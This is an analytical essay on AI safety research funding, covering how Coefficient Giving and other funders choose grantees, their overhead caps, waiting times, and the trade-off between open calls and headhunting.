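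Suppose an economist applies for funding to study when AI agents collude, using auction theory. A machine learning specialist reading her application may not know whether her theorem would be new or which economics journals are hard to get into. The specialist can reject the application, ask an economist, or rely on other signals, such as her university and who recommends her. Reputation probably counts most when readers know too little to judge the work themselves, which is most likely to happen with outsiders from other fields.

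Some unfamiliar methods fitted the call better. One starred area was estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to find by random sampling. Statisticians who study floods or bank failures work on similar problems. A statistician who applied would have brought a new method to a question staff already understood, so staff could at least have judged whether the answer would be useful.

Open Philanthropy drew up the areas in consultation with its technical advisers. It also thanked seven people outside its staff, including the AI safety researchers Geoffrey Irving and Marius Hobbhahn, for commenting on drafts of its 2025 call for proposals on testing what AI models can do. Anyone who comments on a draft learns what the funder wants before the public does. It isn't public whether any of the seven later applied or helped review applications.

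### Who becomes a grantmaker

The technical team had only three grantmakers in late 2025, so their backgrounds could affect which methods and people seemed familiar. The comments on the May 2026 post partly show how the funder hires for its AI work.

One commenter asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't recruit from the many bright young people who wanted grantmaking jobs. A staff member had earlier told him that grantmakers needed about six years' experience. The post's author, who manages one of the teams, partly disagreed, saying that some roles required several years' experience but generalists could often start straight after a first degree, or during or after graduate school. The manager named four people on the team who had done so and had moved a great deal of money within 18 months.

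Another commenter then claimed that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford, and argued that graduates of other universities would want to know this before judging their own chances. Nobody in the exchange seems to have confirmed or denied it. If the claim is true, some of the funder's evaluators come from a narrow set of famous universities, much like its PhD fellows, most of whom were at just three. But four people on one team are weak evidence about the whole staff, and there is no evidence that they prefer applicants with degrees like their own.

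In the same discussion, the Survival and Flourishing Fund came up as a funder that hires temporary evaluators for a month or two. The first commenter, who had sometimes been one of them, described them as people who had been in the community for a while. So a funder can bring in new evaluators without including anyone who lacks ties to the community. The manager thought Coefficient Giving's own work needed more time and context because much of it is planning and headhunting, not only answering applications. That is a reasonable argument for permanent staff, but it is weaker for an RFP, where most of the work is answering applications.

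### Nominations at FAR.AI

Levine's guidance for a funder faced with many small, similar grants is to consider making one large grant to an organisation better placed to choose among them. Open Philanthropy did something like this with FAR.AI, through a $12 million grant that Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* dates to June 2024.

But FAR.AI was short of evaluators too, which is why it relies on nominations. Besides the grant to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley, its *Grantmaking* page lists three more, also to people at universities:

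- Wenbo Guo at the University of California, Santa Barbara, for automated tests that attack language models during and after training
- Ashwinee Panda at Maryland, for making safety training harder to undo
- Florian Tramer at ETH Zurich, for work on several weaknesses, including poisoned training data and the theft of models.

These three grants are all for research on attacks and defences, one of FAR.AI's own specialities. One would expect this if experts nominate people whose work they know, but four grants are too few to show a pattern. FAR.AI doesn't give the grant amounts, so it is unclear how much of the $12 million it has spent.

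Through nomination, a colleague can put forward a professor in Zurich who might never see an announcement from a non-profit in California, and FAR.AI gets an opinion from someone who has presumably read his work. But a researcher whom no nominator knows can't easily meet one, because FAR.AI's page doesn't name the nominators.

In June 2026, two years after the grant, FAR.AI was still promising to launch public calls "soon", and it doesn't appear to have opened one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes plans to at least double the number of researchers, add a technical governance team, offer fellowships and internships, and hold more events, but it doesn't mention public grants. FAR.AI may have raised that money for these other projects, but a newcomer still needs a nominator.

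### Remedies and what they cost

Publishing the criteria is the easiest remedy, and several funders have tried it. The governance call included a detailed list. The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on cooperation between AI systems, and its *Assessment Criteria* has five headings, including the importance of the results, the chance of success, and whether someone else would soon do similar work anyway. A stranger who reads them knows what to write about. But the chance of success depends partly on the team's ability, so reviewers can still give weight to reputation while following the criteria exactly.

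Funders can also answer questions in public. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes a joint call in the summer of 2026, for which Schmidt Sciences scheduled two webinars and kept a list of questions and answers that it could update. This takes perhaps a few days' work and gives everyone some of the help that insiders get from talking to staff.

Outside reviewers cost more than staff. The Future of Life Institute, the NSF and the UK AI Security Institute all used them. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant*, which awards about $5 million a year, uses a cheaper process in which staff read every proposal and send only the strong ones to technical advisers. They aim to decide within eight weeks of each quarterly deadline. However, staff may reject a proposal with an unfamiliar method before any adviser sees it. Outsiders from other fields would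 gain more if staff also sent advisers the proposals they felt unable to judge. Coefficient Giving can already consult advisers on applications to its calls for proposals, but it has warned applicants that some advisers have little time.

Of these remedies, feedback varies most from call to call. The NSF sent rejected applicants their full reviews, and staff on the 2025 technical call could ask for a revised EOI. Open Philanthropy planned to give no feedback on most EOIs in the governance and evaluation calls, so that staff could focus on the most promising ones.

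Feedback takes staff time, and it can also mislead applicants. Open Philanthropy's *Managing Funder-Grantee Dynamics Responsibly* describes how a funder's casual remark can lead people to change their plans against their better judgment, or to put a lot of work into something the funder never meant to support. This is a good argument against vague encouragement, but a weaker one against telling an applicant plainly why she was rejected. Staff could choose from a few standard reasons, such as "outside our areas", "too little evidence that the team can do this" or "we couldn't assess the method". An outsider told that staff couldn't assess her method would know to look for a different funder or a better-known collaborator, and wouldn't conclude that her idea was bad.

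Some Open Philanthropy teams have offered to pay rejected applicants for their time. Under the funder's *Grant investigation policy*, these teams could recommend up to $2,500 for the first 2 to 10 hours an applicant spent on an unsuccessful investigation, and up to $250 for each hour after that. Someone who spent 20 hours could receive up to $5,000. That would matter to an independent researcher with no salary, but payment is at the funder's discretion, and it isn't clear whether the AI teams offer it.

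A blind first stage, in which staff read applications without names, is the most direct way to stop a familiar name from helping an applicant. Open Philanthropy described no such stage in its 2021, governance or 2025 technical calls. The 300-word EOI would suit blind reading well, because it has little room for anything beyond the idea. Staff could look at names and records once they had the full proposal.

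One objection is that readers in a small field will sometimes guess who wrote an application, especially if it builds on the author's earlier work. Another is that staff would invite some people who have good ideas but can't carry them out, which would waste both the staff's and the applicants' time.

Staff time is easier to estimate. Suppose a call draws 400 EOIs and staff invite 50 full proposals. The minutes and hours below are guesses.

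| Remedy | Extra work | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Blind first stage | Remove names from 400 EOIs, 2 minutes each | 13 hours |
| Short feedback | Write to 350 rejected applicants, 10 minutes each | 58 hours |
| Outside reviewers | 3 reviewers for each of 50 proposals, 3 hours each | 450 hours |

At $100 an hour, the outside reviewers would cost $45,000, or about 0.1% of a $40 million call. The funder could easily afford that, but it might struggle to find 450 hours of reviewing time from people who know the subject, don't want a grant themselves, and aren't already advising someone else.

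The blind stage is easy enough to try as an experiment. Two members of staff could read the same EOIs, one with names and one without, and compare their choices. If the reader without names picked noticeably more applicants without connections, the names were affecting the result. That might be for a good reason, since a reader who recognises a name may also know what that person has achieved. To find out, staff would have to invite full proposals from everyone either reader chose and see which reader's choices turned out better.

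## Overhead limits, decision times and university timetables

When Coefficient Giving funds a professor, it normally pays her university, which signs the contract and employs her staff. So even after the funder approves her project, the university must accept the terms, and the money must arrive at a time when she can use it to hire someone.

### The 10% limit

American universities negotiate an overhead rate with the federal government. At a rate of 50%, a university can claim up to 50 cents for maintenance, IT and administration on top of each dollar of direct costs, such as salaries and computing time. *White House Proposes Indirect Changes to Indirect Costs* (Zhang, 2026) reports that some universities have rates of 60% or higher, and *Yale Challenges NSF's Indirect Cost Cap* (Ayele, 2026) gives Yale's rate as 67%.

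The 10% limit in Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call is also the funder's general rule. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* applies it to all universities and community colleges. The 10% is calculated on direct costs, so a university can take $10 for overhead from a $110 grant but not from a $100 grant.

Suppose a professor needs $500,000 for direct costs, and her university has negotiated an overhead rate of 55%. For simplicity, the table applies each rate to all her direct costs.

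| Terms | Overhead | Total grant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated rate of 55% | $275,000 | $775,000 | $0 |
| 15%, the limit NSF tried to impose in 2025 | $75,000 | $575,000 | $200,000 |
| 10% of direct costs, Coefficient Giving | $50,000 | $550,000 | $225,000 |

The university would expect $275,000 and receive $50,000, a gap of $225,000. The real gap is often smaller, because negotiated rates usually apply to "modified total direct costs", which exclude some spending. GiveWell's *Policy on Indirect Costs* (2023) applies its 10% limit to a similar base, which includes only the first $25,000 of each subgrant (money the university passes on to a partner). Coefficient Giving allows the lead university no overhead on subgrants.

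### Who pays the difference

If the university accepts the grant, it has to find the $225,000 elsewhere, for example from tuition fees, its endowment or the professor's department. Michael Crair, Yale's vice provost for research, argued against the federal limit by saying that "indirect costs are research costs". A university that sees overhead this way counts every grant with a low limit as a loss, and may refuse the grant or insist that the professor find the rest.

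Poorer universities have more reason to refuse. *Capped Costs, Increasing Pressures*, a paper from the American education union NEA, argues that smaller institutions would suffer most from federal limits because they have fewer other sources of money. The same is probably true of philanthropic limits, so the 10% rule may favour professors at rich universities.

But $225,000 probably overstates what this project would cost the university. A negotiated rate averages many kinds of research, including work in expensive laboratories, but someone who studies language models may need only a few desks and rented computing time. The university also has to maintain most of its buildings whether or not she wins the grant.

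Low limits are common among foundations, too. Carnegie Mellon's list for its researchers gives limits of 10% for the Gates Foundation, 20% for the Ford Foundation and 0% for the Grable Foundation. The Hewlett Foundation's *Hewlett Indirect Cost Policy* (2019) normally allows universities 10% of the total grant, or about 11% of direct costs. A research office that already handles such grants would have little reason to object to Coefficient Giving's limit. There seems to be no public case of a university refusing a grant from the 2025 call because of the limit, though a professor whose university objected might never have applied.

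The professor can narrow the gap by listing more of her costs as direct. Coefficient Giving counts an expense as indirect if it supports the organisation's general running rather than a specific project, so she could perhaps budget for a few hours a week of an administrator's time on her project.

Open Philanthropy also offered a possible way round the limit. Some universities waive overhead on donations, and the funder might send them the money as a gift through their gift office. Applicants had to request this in their proposal, and the funder's staff would settle the details with the university after approving the grant. A gift avoids a university's rule against low overhead, but it doesn't cover the cost of the building. If the university waives all overhead, the gap in the example grows to $275,000.

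### Overhead on federal grants

In its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, NSF let universities charge their negotiated overhead rates. It also barred them from volunteering to pay part of a project's costs, so a rich university couldn't make its proposal more attractive that way.

However, overhead counted towards the programme's budget limits. At an overhead rate of 55%, the maximum Foundation award of $800,000 paid for about $516,000 of research. The same amount from Coefficient Giving would pay for about $727,000, or 41% more. A professor might therefore prefer the philanthropic grant even though her university would prefer the federal one.

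Through this arrangement, Open Philanthropy also helped pay for overhead it would have refused to pay directly. If the universities charged 55% on average, about $1.8 million of its $5 million contribution went to overhead, compared with about $450,000 under its own limit.

Federal rates have been in dispute since early 2025, when the Trump administration began trying to limit them to 15%. NSF announced its limit on 2 May 2025. The Association of American Universities sued with two other associations and 13 universities, and a federal judge struck the limit down on 20 June. The government dropped its appeal in September, which made the ruling final. Similar limits at other agencies also failed. The government moved to drop its appeals over the Defense and Energy department limits in February and March 2026, and in April it let the deadline pass for taking the National Institutes of Health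 case to the Supreme Court, according to APLU, an association of public universities.

The administration then turned to how agencies choose grantees. In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a rule that would leave negotiated rates alone but tell agencies to prefer institutions with lower ones, "all else being equal", and would have political appointees make the decisions. Congress stopped OMB from finalising the rule before 11 December (Lieberman, 2026, *Averting a Shutdown, Congress Punts Federal Spending Decisions to December*). NSF had planned similar changes, mainly to make grants easier to cancel and to restrict spending on publication, but dropped them in November, according to Knott (2026, *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*).

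As of mid-November 2026, the negotiated overhead rates still apply. If the OMB rule takes effect, a professor at Yale could lose a federal grant to a similarly strong applicant at a university with a lower rate. Coefficient Giving has no similar reason to prefer the university with the lower rate, because it pays at most 10% overhead to either.

### From application to decision

| | 2021 call | 2025 call | NSF programme, first round |
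|---|---|---|---|
| Target for a decision | About 10 weeks after the deadline | 2 weeks for the EOI, then about 2 months for the full proposal | 6 months after the deadline |
| Actual dates | Awards dated April 2022, 11 to 15 weeks after the extended deadline | No confirmed dates | Awards public by 12 December 2023, 200 days after the deadline |

The 2025 call, which looks fastest, took longer once the time applicants needed to write the full proposal is included. Open Philanthropy recommended sending the proposal within six weeks of the invitation, and someone who took all six weeks could expect a decision about four months after first applying. In 2021 Open Philanthropy aimed to decide sooner, but it counted from the January deadline, so anyone who applied in November had to wait for that deadline as well.

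Successful applicants also have to wait for payment after the decision. American universities typically waited 50 days in 2024, which would bring the total wait for a successful applicant to the 2025 call to about five and a half months. If Anudeep Das's grant came through the call and he applied by the April deadline, the University of Waterloo announced it at least 167 days after he applied, also about five and a half months.

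NSF's first round seems to have run close to its six-month target, since the awards may have been made some time before the news reports. NSF warned that proposals from new awardees might take longer, and that professors who hired anyone before a grants officer had signed did so at their own risk. NSF proposals also take far more work to write. R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it* gives the agency's own estimate of 120 hours each. With more than 43,000 proposals and about 8,300 awards a year, applicants spend roughly 620 hours for every award.

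The target from 2023 may also be a poor guide to current waiting times. Quinn (2026), in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, reports that NSF had made significantly fewer awards than usual as its financial year was ending in September 2026.

### Two-year grants and five-year students

An American PhD usually takes five years or more. Most departments choose their new students over the winter, make their offers by April and expect them to start in the autumn. A professor who won a grant in the 2021 call and wanted to recruit a student specially for it might have faced this timetable:

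- **April 2022:** Open Philanthropy approves the grant, after most departments have made their offers for the coming autumn.
- **June 2022:** The money arrives, if payment takes about 50 days, and the two years begin.
- **September 2023:** The new student starts.
- **June 2024:** The grant ends, nine months into her PhD.

The professor could do better by asking for a later start or taking on a student the department had already admitted. But even a perfectly timed grant would leave her with three more years to pay for, compared with one or two under an NSF award of the maximum length.

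A two-year grant suits a postdoctoral researcher, or a third-year student who needs support until she finishes, but people at those stages usually have a subject already. A first-year student is much easier to interest in a new subject but the hardest to support with a two-year grant. The time limit therefore favours professors who already have people working on the funder's problem over outsiders to the subject, who would have to train someone.

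A two-year grant is also harder on junior professors. An established professor can move a student to another grant when the money runs out, and many departments pay students to teach. Someone setting up her first lab may have no other grant, so admitting a student on two years' funding would be a risk.

The 2021 call's exception for outside rules might have covered a university's requirement that students have guaranteed funding. A successful grantee could also get more money later, as David Bau did, but a professor can't promise a student a salary that depends on an invitation to apply again.

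The funder often gave longer grants outside its calls for projects, such as four years for David Krueger, three for Jacob Steinhardt's lab and up to five for its PhD fellows. Short grants are a sensible way to limit the risk of funding people the staff don't know. But this meant the shortest grants tended to go to strangers who applied through a call, who often had the fewest other possible funders.

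Single projects in the 2025 call were no longer than that, but Open Philanthropy didn't state a typical length for its start-up packages, so those may have been a better way to fund a whole PhD.

### Independent researchers and applicants abroad

Independent researchers avoid most of these problems. Coefficient Giving states its overhead limit only for universities and community colleges, and independent researchers can start as soon as the money arrives. But they have to include their own desk, computer and health insurance in their budgets, and a four-month wait is harder without a salary.

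Neither independent researchers nor foreign universities could apply to the NSF programme. Foreign universities could apply to Open Philanthropy, but they waited longer for the money, with a median of 76 days in 2024. The 10% overhead limit applies to them too. Most have no negotiated American rate to compare it with, so the gap depends on how they calculate research costs at home. The two-year limit may be less of a problem for them, because a British PhD usually takes three or four years and a two-year grant covers at least half of it.

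Foreign universities could soon find it harder to get federal money from any agency. OMB has proposed that federal research awards go only to organisations set up under American law, according to Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules* (2026).

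## Why the funder moves between open calls and headhunting

In January 2026 Coefficient Giving closed its call for AI governance proposals so that its staff could do more headhunting. It was about to triple its spending on AI safety but was short of people to investigate grants, and open calls take up investigators' time differently from headhunting.

### What an hour of staff time buys

Anyone can answer an open call, so how much staff have to read depends largely on how many people apply. One RFP might bring in 500 projects, according to 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Grantmaking for AI safety*. The guide's author used to work for Coefficient Giving, the main funder of 80,000 Hours. At ten minutes each, staff could read 500 short applications in about 83 hours, but investigating the applicants they like takes far longer.

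Headhunting requires staff to find a founder themselves. 80,000 Hours reports that one grantmaker travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a company and help run an AI safety organisation. That trip worked, but staff could spend weeks on a search and find nobody to fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the funder's AI governance team, has said that headhunting takes far more staff time per dollar than handling applications and renewals.

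If open calls move more money per hour of staff time than headhunting does, a shortage of staff is by itself a reason to keep them running. The good done by an hour of work is the money it moves multiplied by the good each dollar does. Suppose an hour spent on applications moves $30,000 and an hour of headhunting moves $10,000. Headhunting is the better use of the hour only if each of its dollars does more than three times as much good.

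Muehlhauser's team evidently thinks open calls leave gaps, because it hadn't received good applications for much of the work it wanted most. The gaps he listed in late 2025 and 2026 included a credible scorecard for AI companies, software to stop thieves from copying a company's models, and policy work in countries the field had neglected. A funder could receive many more applications without getting one for any of these projects.

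The technical team had a similar problem. Before the funder changed its name, Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker on the team, wrote that a staff shortage had limited its grants for a year or two. But when the staff looked for missed opportunities, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. The 2025 technical call then attracted "substantial interest", so some projects may appear only after a funder has described them. Jake Mendel also works on technical grants. His ways of getting better proposals include writing RFPs and pitching research agendas to individual researchers. A detailed RFP can replace some headhunting if the right people read it.

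### The closing of the governance call

Open Philanthropy hoped to keep the governance form open indefinitely but warned that it might have to pause if it lacked the staff to evaluate applicants. The form stayed open for at least 15 months, until 25 January 2026.

Coefficient Giving wanted more time to look for gaps in the field. It also said it was excited about the applications it had funded and expected to give more to AI governance in 2026, so neither weak applicants nor a smaller budget seems to explain the decision. Muehlhauser said in May that his team had shifted towards headhunting as it came to expect powerful AI sooner, but would rather have had enough staff to run open calls as well. Coefficient Giving said it would probably open more governance calls but didn't say when, and it doesn't appear to have opened one since.

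The terms of the call may have helped create the gaps. Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would typically not fund new organisations with several aims, and would consider a new one only for a focused project. It usually preferred to start a new grantee on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Someone capable of building a large auditing organisation from nothing could reasonably have concluded that the funder didn't want one. Such people might not have applied anyway, but their absence is weak evidence that open calls can't attract founders.

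Some calls close for reasons other than staff time. On 7 February 2026 Coefficient Giving stopped taking applications to a call on AI for forecasting and reasoning, and 18 days later it announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call. It promised to finish evaluating the proposals but expected to fund fewer than it had planned.

The biosecurity team opened a call that spring, with a first application of up to 500 words, because it thought time was short and wanted to expand its grants quickly. Scott Alexander included the announcement in *Open Thread 428* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Another team closed its call, also because its work was urgent. The two teams may have differed in whether they expected the projects they wanted to arrive by application.

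### Fewer hours per dollar

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It is hiring, but still describes staff time as the main limit on how much it can do.

Larger grants let the same grantmakers give out more money. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Kairos, which helps bring people into AI safety, has $50 million for two years and will use some of it to start new organisations. The largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation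 led by Geoffrey Irving.

Open Philanthropy offered grants of $50,000 or more in its 2025 technical call. It would have to make 3,200 grants of $50,000 to spend the $160 million it gave Resolution. The table compares three ways of spending that amount. The hours are guesses: ten minutes to read a first application, ten hours to investigate a grant made through a call, and 500 hours to investigate the one very large grant. The assumed success rate for applicants, 6%, is about the rate in the 2026 grantmaking.ai round.

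| Size of each grant | Grants | Applications | Staff hours | Money moved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000, the minimum in the 2025 call | 3,200 | about 53,000 | about 41,000 | $3,900 |
| $490,000, the average of the five known 2025 amounts | about 330 | about 5,400 | about 4,200 | $38,000 |
| $160 million, Resolution | 1 | none | 500 | $320,000 |

On these guesses, one person would need about 23 years to handle the $50,000 grants. Even if the Resolution grant took 5,000 hours, that would be only an eighth of the time. Headhunting therefore takes a lot of time per dollar when the founder ends up with $1 million, but it can take very little when she ends up with $100 million.

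Very large grants mostly go to people the staff already trust, and it would be reckless to do otherwise. Redwood and Epoch were existing grantees, and Irving had commented on drafts of another of the funder's calls in 2025. But strangers earn that trust through small grants, like the $250,000 that started MATS, and somebody has to make them. A funder that doesn't make grants of that size may save staff time now but have fewer proven organisations to choose from in five years.

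Open Philanthropy suggested in the governance call that other funders should ideally take projects below $200,000 a year. This division makes sense if the others have enough money, but the three funders that took general applications supplied only about 7% of the field's funding in 2025.

### Twelve days for a mathematicians' institute

Personal contact can also be much faster. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days, about a tenth of the four months that an applicant to the 2025 technical call might wait.

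Some of that difference is unrelated to how the two applicants reached the funder. By 2026 Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations and cut steps from its approval process, which could also speed up decisions on an open call. A Fields Medal also removes most doubts about a mathematician's ability.

Speed matters most for people who have another job waiting. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI laboratory and wanted to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thinks the grant probably wouldn't have happened if the funder had been slower. Professors with permanent posts can usually wait four months, so they lose much less by applying through an open call.

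The institute may turn out to be more open to outsiders than the grant that created it. In *Open Thread 451*, Alexander relayed its plan to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and expand to between 30 and 100 by that September. Many would presumably come from outside AI safety. A mathematician who would have needed a research proposal for the 2025 call can now apply for a job, if he is willing to move to the San Francisco Bay Area.

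### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, which opened in September 2026, is a public call for founders of AI safety initiatives, but staff are also seeking out founders directly. According to *About Project Tailwind*, they are recruiting talent scouts, paying a bounty to people who refer successful founders, doing more direct outreach, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organisations.

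The funder takes the safety systems of older industries as its model. Aviation has accident investigators and finance has independent auditors, but people have only recently begun to build similar institutions for AI. Tailwind is for "philanthropic founders", who would start such institutions without expecting large profits.

The grants are correspondingly large. According to Alexander, applicants can get up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation, and more if the team has a strong record. A summary on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, labelled as AI-generated, gives a range from $200,000 to over $200 million and says that proposals from abroad are generally eligible.

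Tailwind best suits people who are outsiders because of where they work, especially those at the leading AI companies. Coefficient Giving thinks many of them could do more good by starting their own projects. Some will have had ties to the AI safety community for years. A former air accident investigator might be an outsider by all three tests and still have experience that the field lacks. She would have to learn a lot about AI first, but she could use one of the smaller grants to work out her idea.

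It offers little to a professor who wants to hire a student, or to anyone who wants to try the subject for a year before committing. Anudeep Das's $58,100 grant was less than a third of the smallest Tailwind grant on the Opportunities Board. He and his fellow students had an experiment to run and didn't need an organisation.

How far the scouts extend the search depends on whom they know. A scout who has spent ten years inspecting hospitals knows different people from one who runs a course on AI safety. The bounty has the same limitation, because people can only refer founders they have heard of. Someone whom nobody refers can still use the public form. If Tailwind's staff record how each founder reached them, they can see whether the form brings in good organisations that scouts and referrals missed. Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have announced any Tailwind grants yet.

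### Other calls still open

Coefficient Giving is still opening calls in other fields. On 8 September it invited applications from people who want to set up or expand funds in global health and wellbeing. It is offering $200,000 to more than $50 million and expects to make at least 13 grants. It wants these funds to also distribute other donors' money, so it is using an open call to create more grantmakers. Its nearest equivalent in AI safety is the money it gave FAR.AI to distribute, for which researchers need a nomination.

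An AI safety researcher with a smaller project can apply to Lightcone Commons, a new platform from the organisation that runs LessWrong. The application (*Apply for funding*) has four questions and is open to individuals, companies and non-profits in most countries. The platform has decided its first round of grants. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (2026), one of its evaluators, put that round at about $20 million and expected the second to finish in January 2027.

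Lightcone Commons recruits outside evaluators to judge these applications, so it doesn't need a large permanent staff. It pays them 2% of the money that donors put under their guidance, or about $400,000 in total if the whole $20 million went through evaluators. They earn the same for recommending one $1 million grant as twenty $50,000 grants, so they too have some reason to prefer large ones. The platform took its method from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn.

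### Alexander's objection

In May 2026 Alexander cited the Survival and Flourishing Fund when he questioned whether Coefficient Giving's staff shortage was real. Muehlhauser had written that for every grantmaker Coefficient Giving failed to hire, millions of dollars would usually sit in an account for another year. Alexander replied with a list of five organisations, including MATS and the AI testing group METR, that he thought could make good use of another $10 million.

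He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's temporary evaluators, who move millions of dollars after a month or two of work, mostly by asking whether an organisation seems good and needs money. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop. He had a stake in the answer because he was an evaluator for the fund that year.

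Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money:

- It wants a variety of funders, and money from anyone other than Coefficient Giving is harder to find.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving requires of a grant.
- Its needs have grown since its last grant, and staff can't investigate every grantee again every few months.
- It is waiting for staff to have time to consider a renewal or a larger grant.

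He also cited the funder's private information about grantees and his team's planning and headhunting, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly doesn't do.

The first two reasons deal with Alexander's dilemma fairly well. Temporary evaluators can find grants that do some good without finding the best use of the money, so both funders can be worth having. Someone hired for six weeks can hardly plan an organisation and find its founder.

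But the last two reasons on the list come close to supporting his point, since deciding whether a known organisation should get more money is exactly what temporary evaluators do.

The fund's evaluators also seem to move money at a comparable rate. According to Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, the fund had $20 million to $40 million to give in its 2026 round and 12 evaluators, six on the main track and three on each of two others. That is $1.7 million to $3.3 million per evaluator for a month or two of work. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move over $30 million in the first year, which averages more than $2.5 million a month. The comparison is rough because the fund's evaluators look at many of the same applications and may not work full time.

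Their speed limits how carefully evaluators can assess applications. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) describes three rounds as an evaluator for the fund. In the latest two, he worked well beyond the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb. That may be good enough for established organisations such as METR, but it is riskier for outsiders, because the easiest rule of thumb for a hurried evaluator is whether he has heard of the applicant.

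Coefficient Giving could avoid some of this by hiring temporary evaluators for individual calls who know the subject. They could read the first applications and investigate the smaller grants, and permanent staff could check their recommendations. The funder would still have to train these evaluators, and some would disappoint. But it closed the governance call altogether, and applicants it doesn't know are better off with an imperfect evaluation than with none.

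### If the balance of money and staff changes

Staff time is the constraint only while money is plentiful, and money may become even more plentiful. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies are public. Austin Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) mentions that Anthropic listed its shares this autumn. If donations grow faster than funders can hire, staff will have even more reason to make very large grants.

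Chen also asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose, say, 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both have a lot of money invested in AI, so a crash could shrink the field's largest sources of funds without reducing the number of grantmakers. The grantmakers would then have more time for each dollar they give out, and could much more easily consider a $50,000 proposal from an unknown professor.
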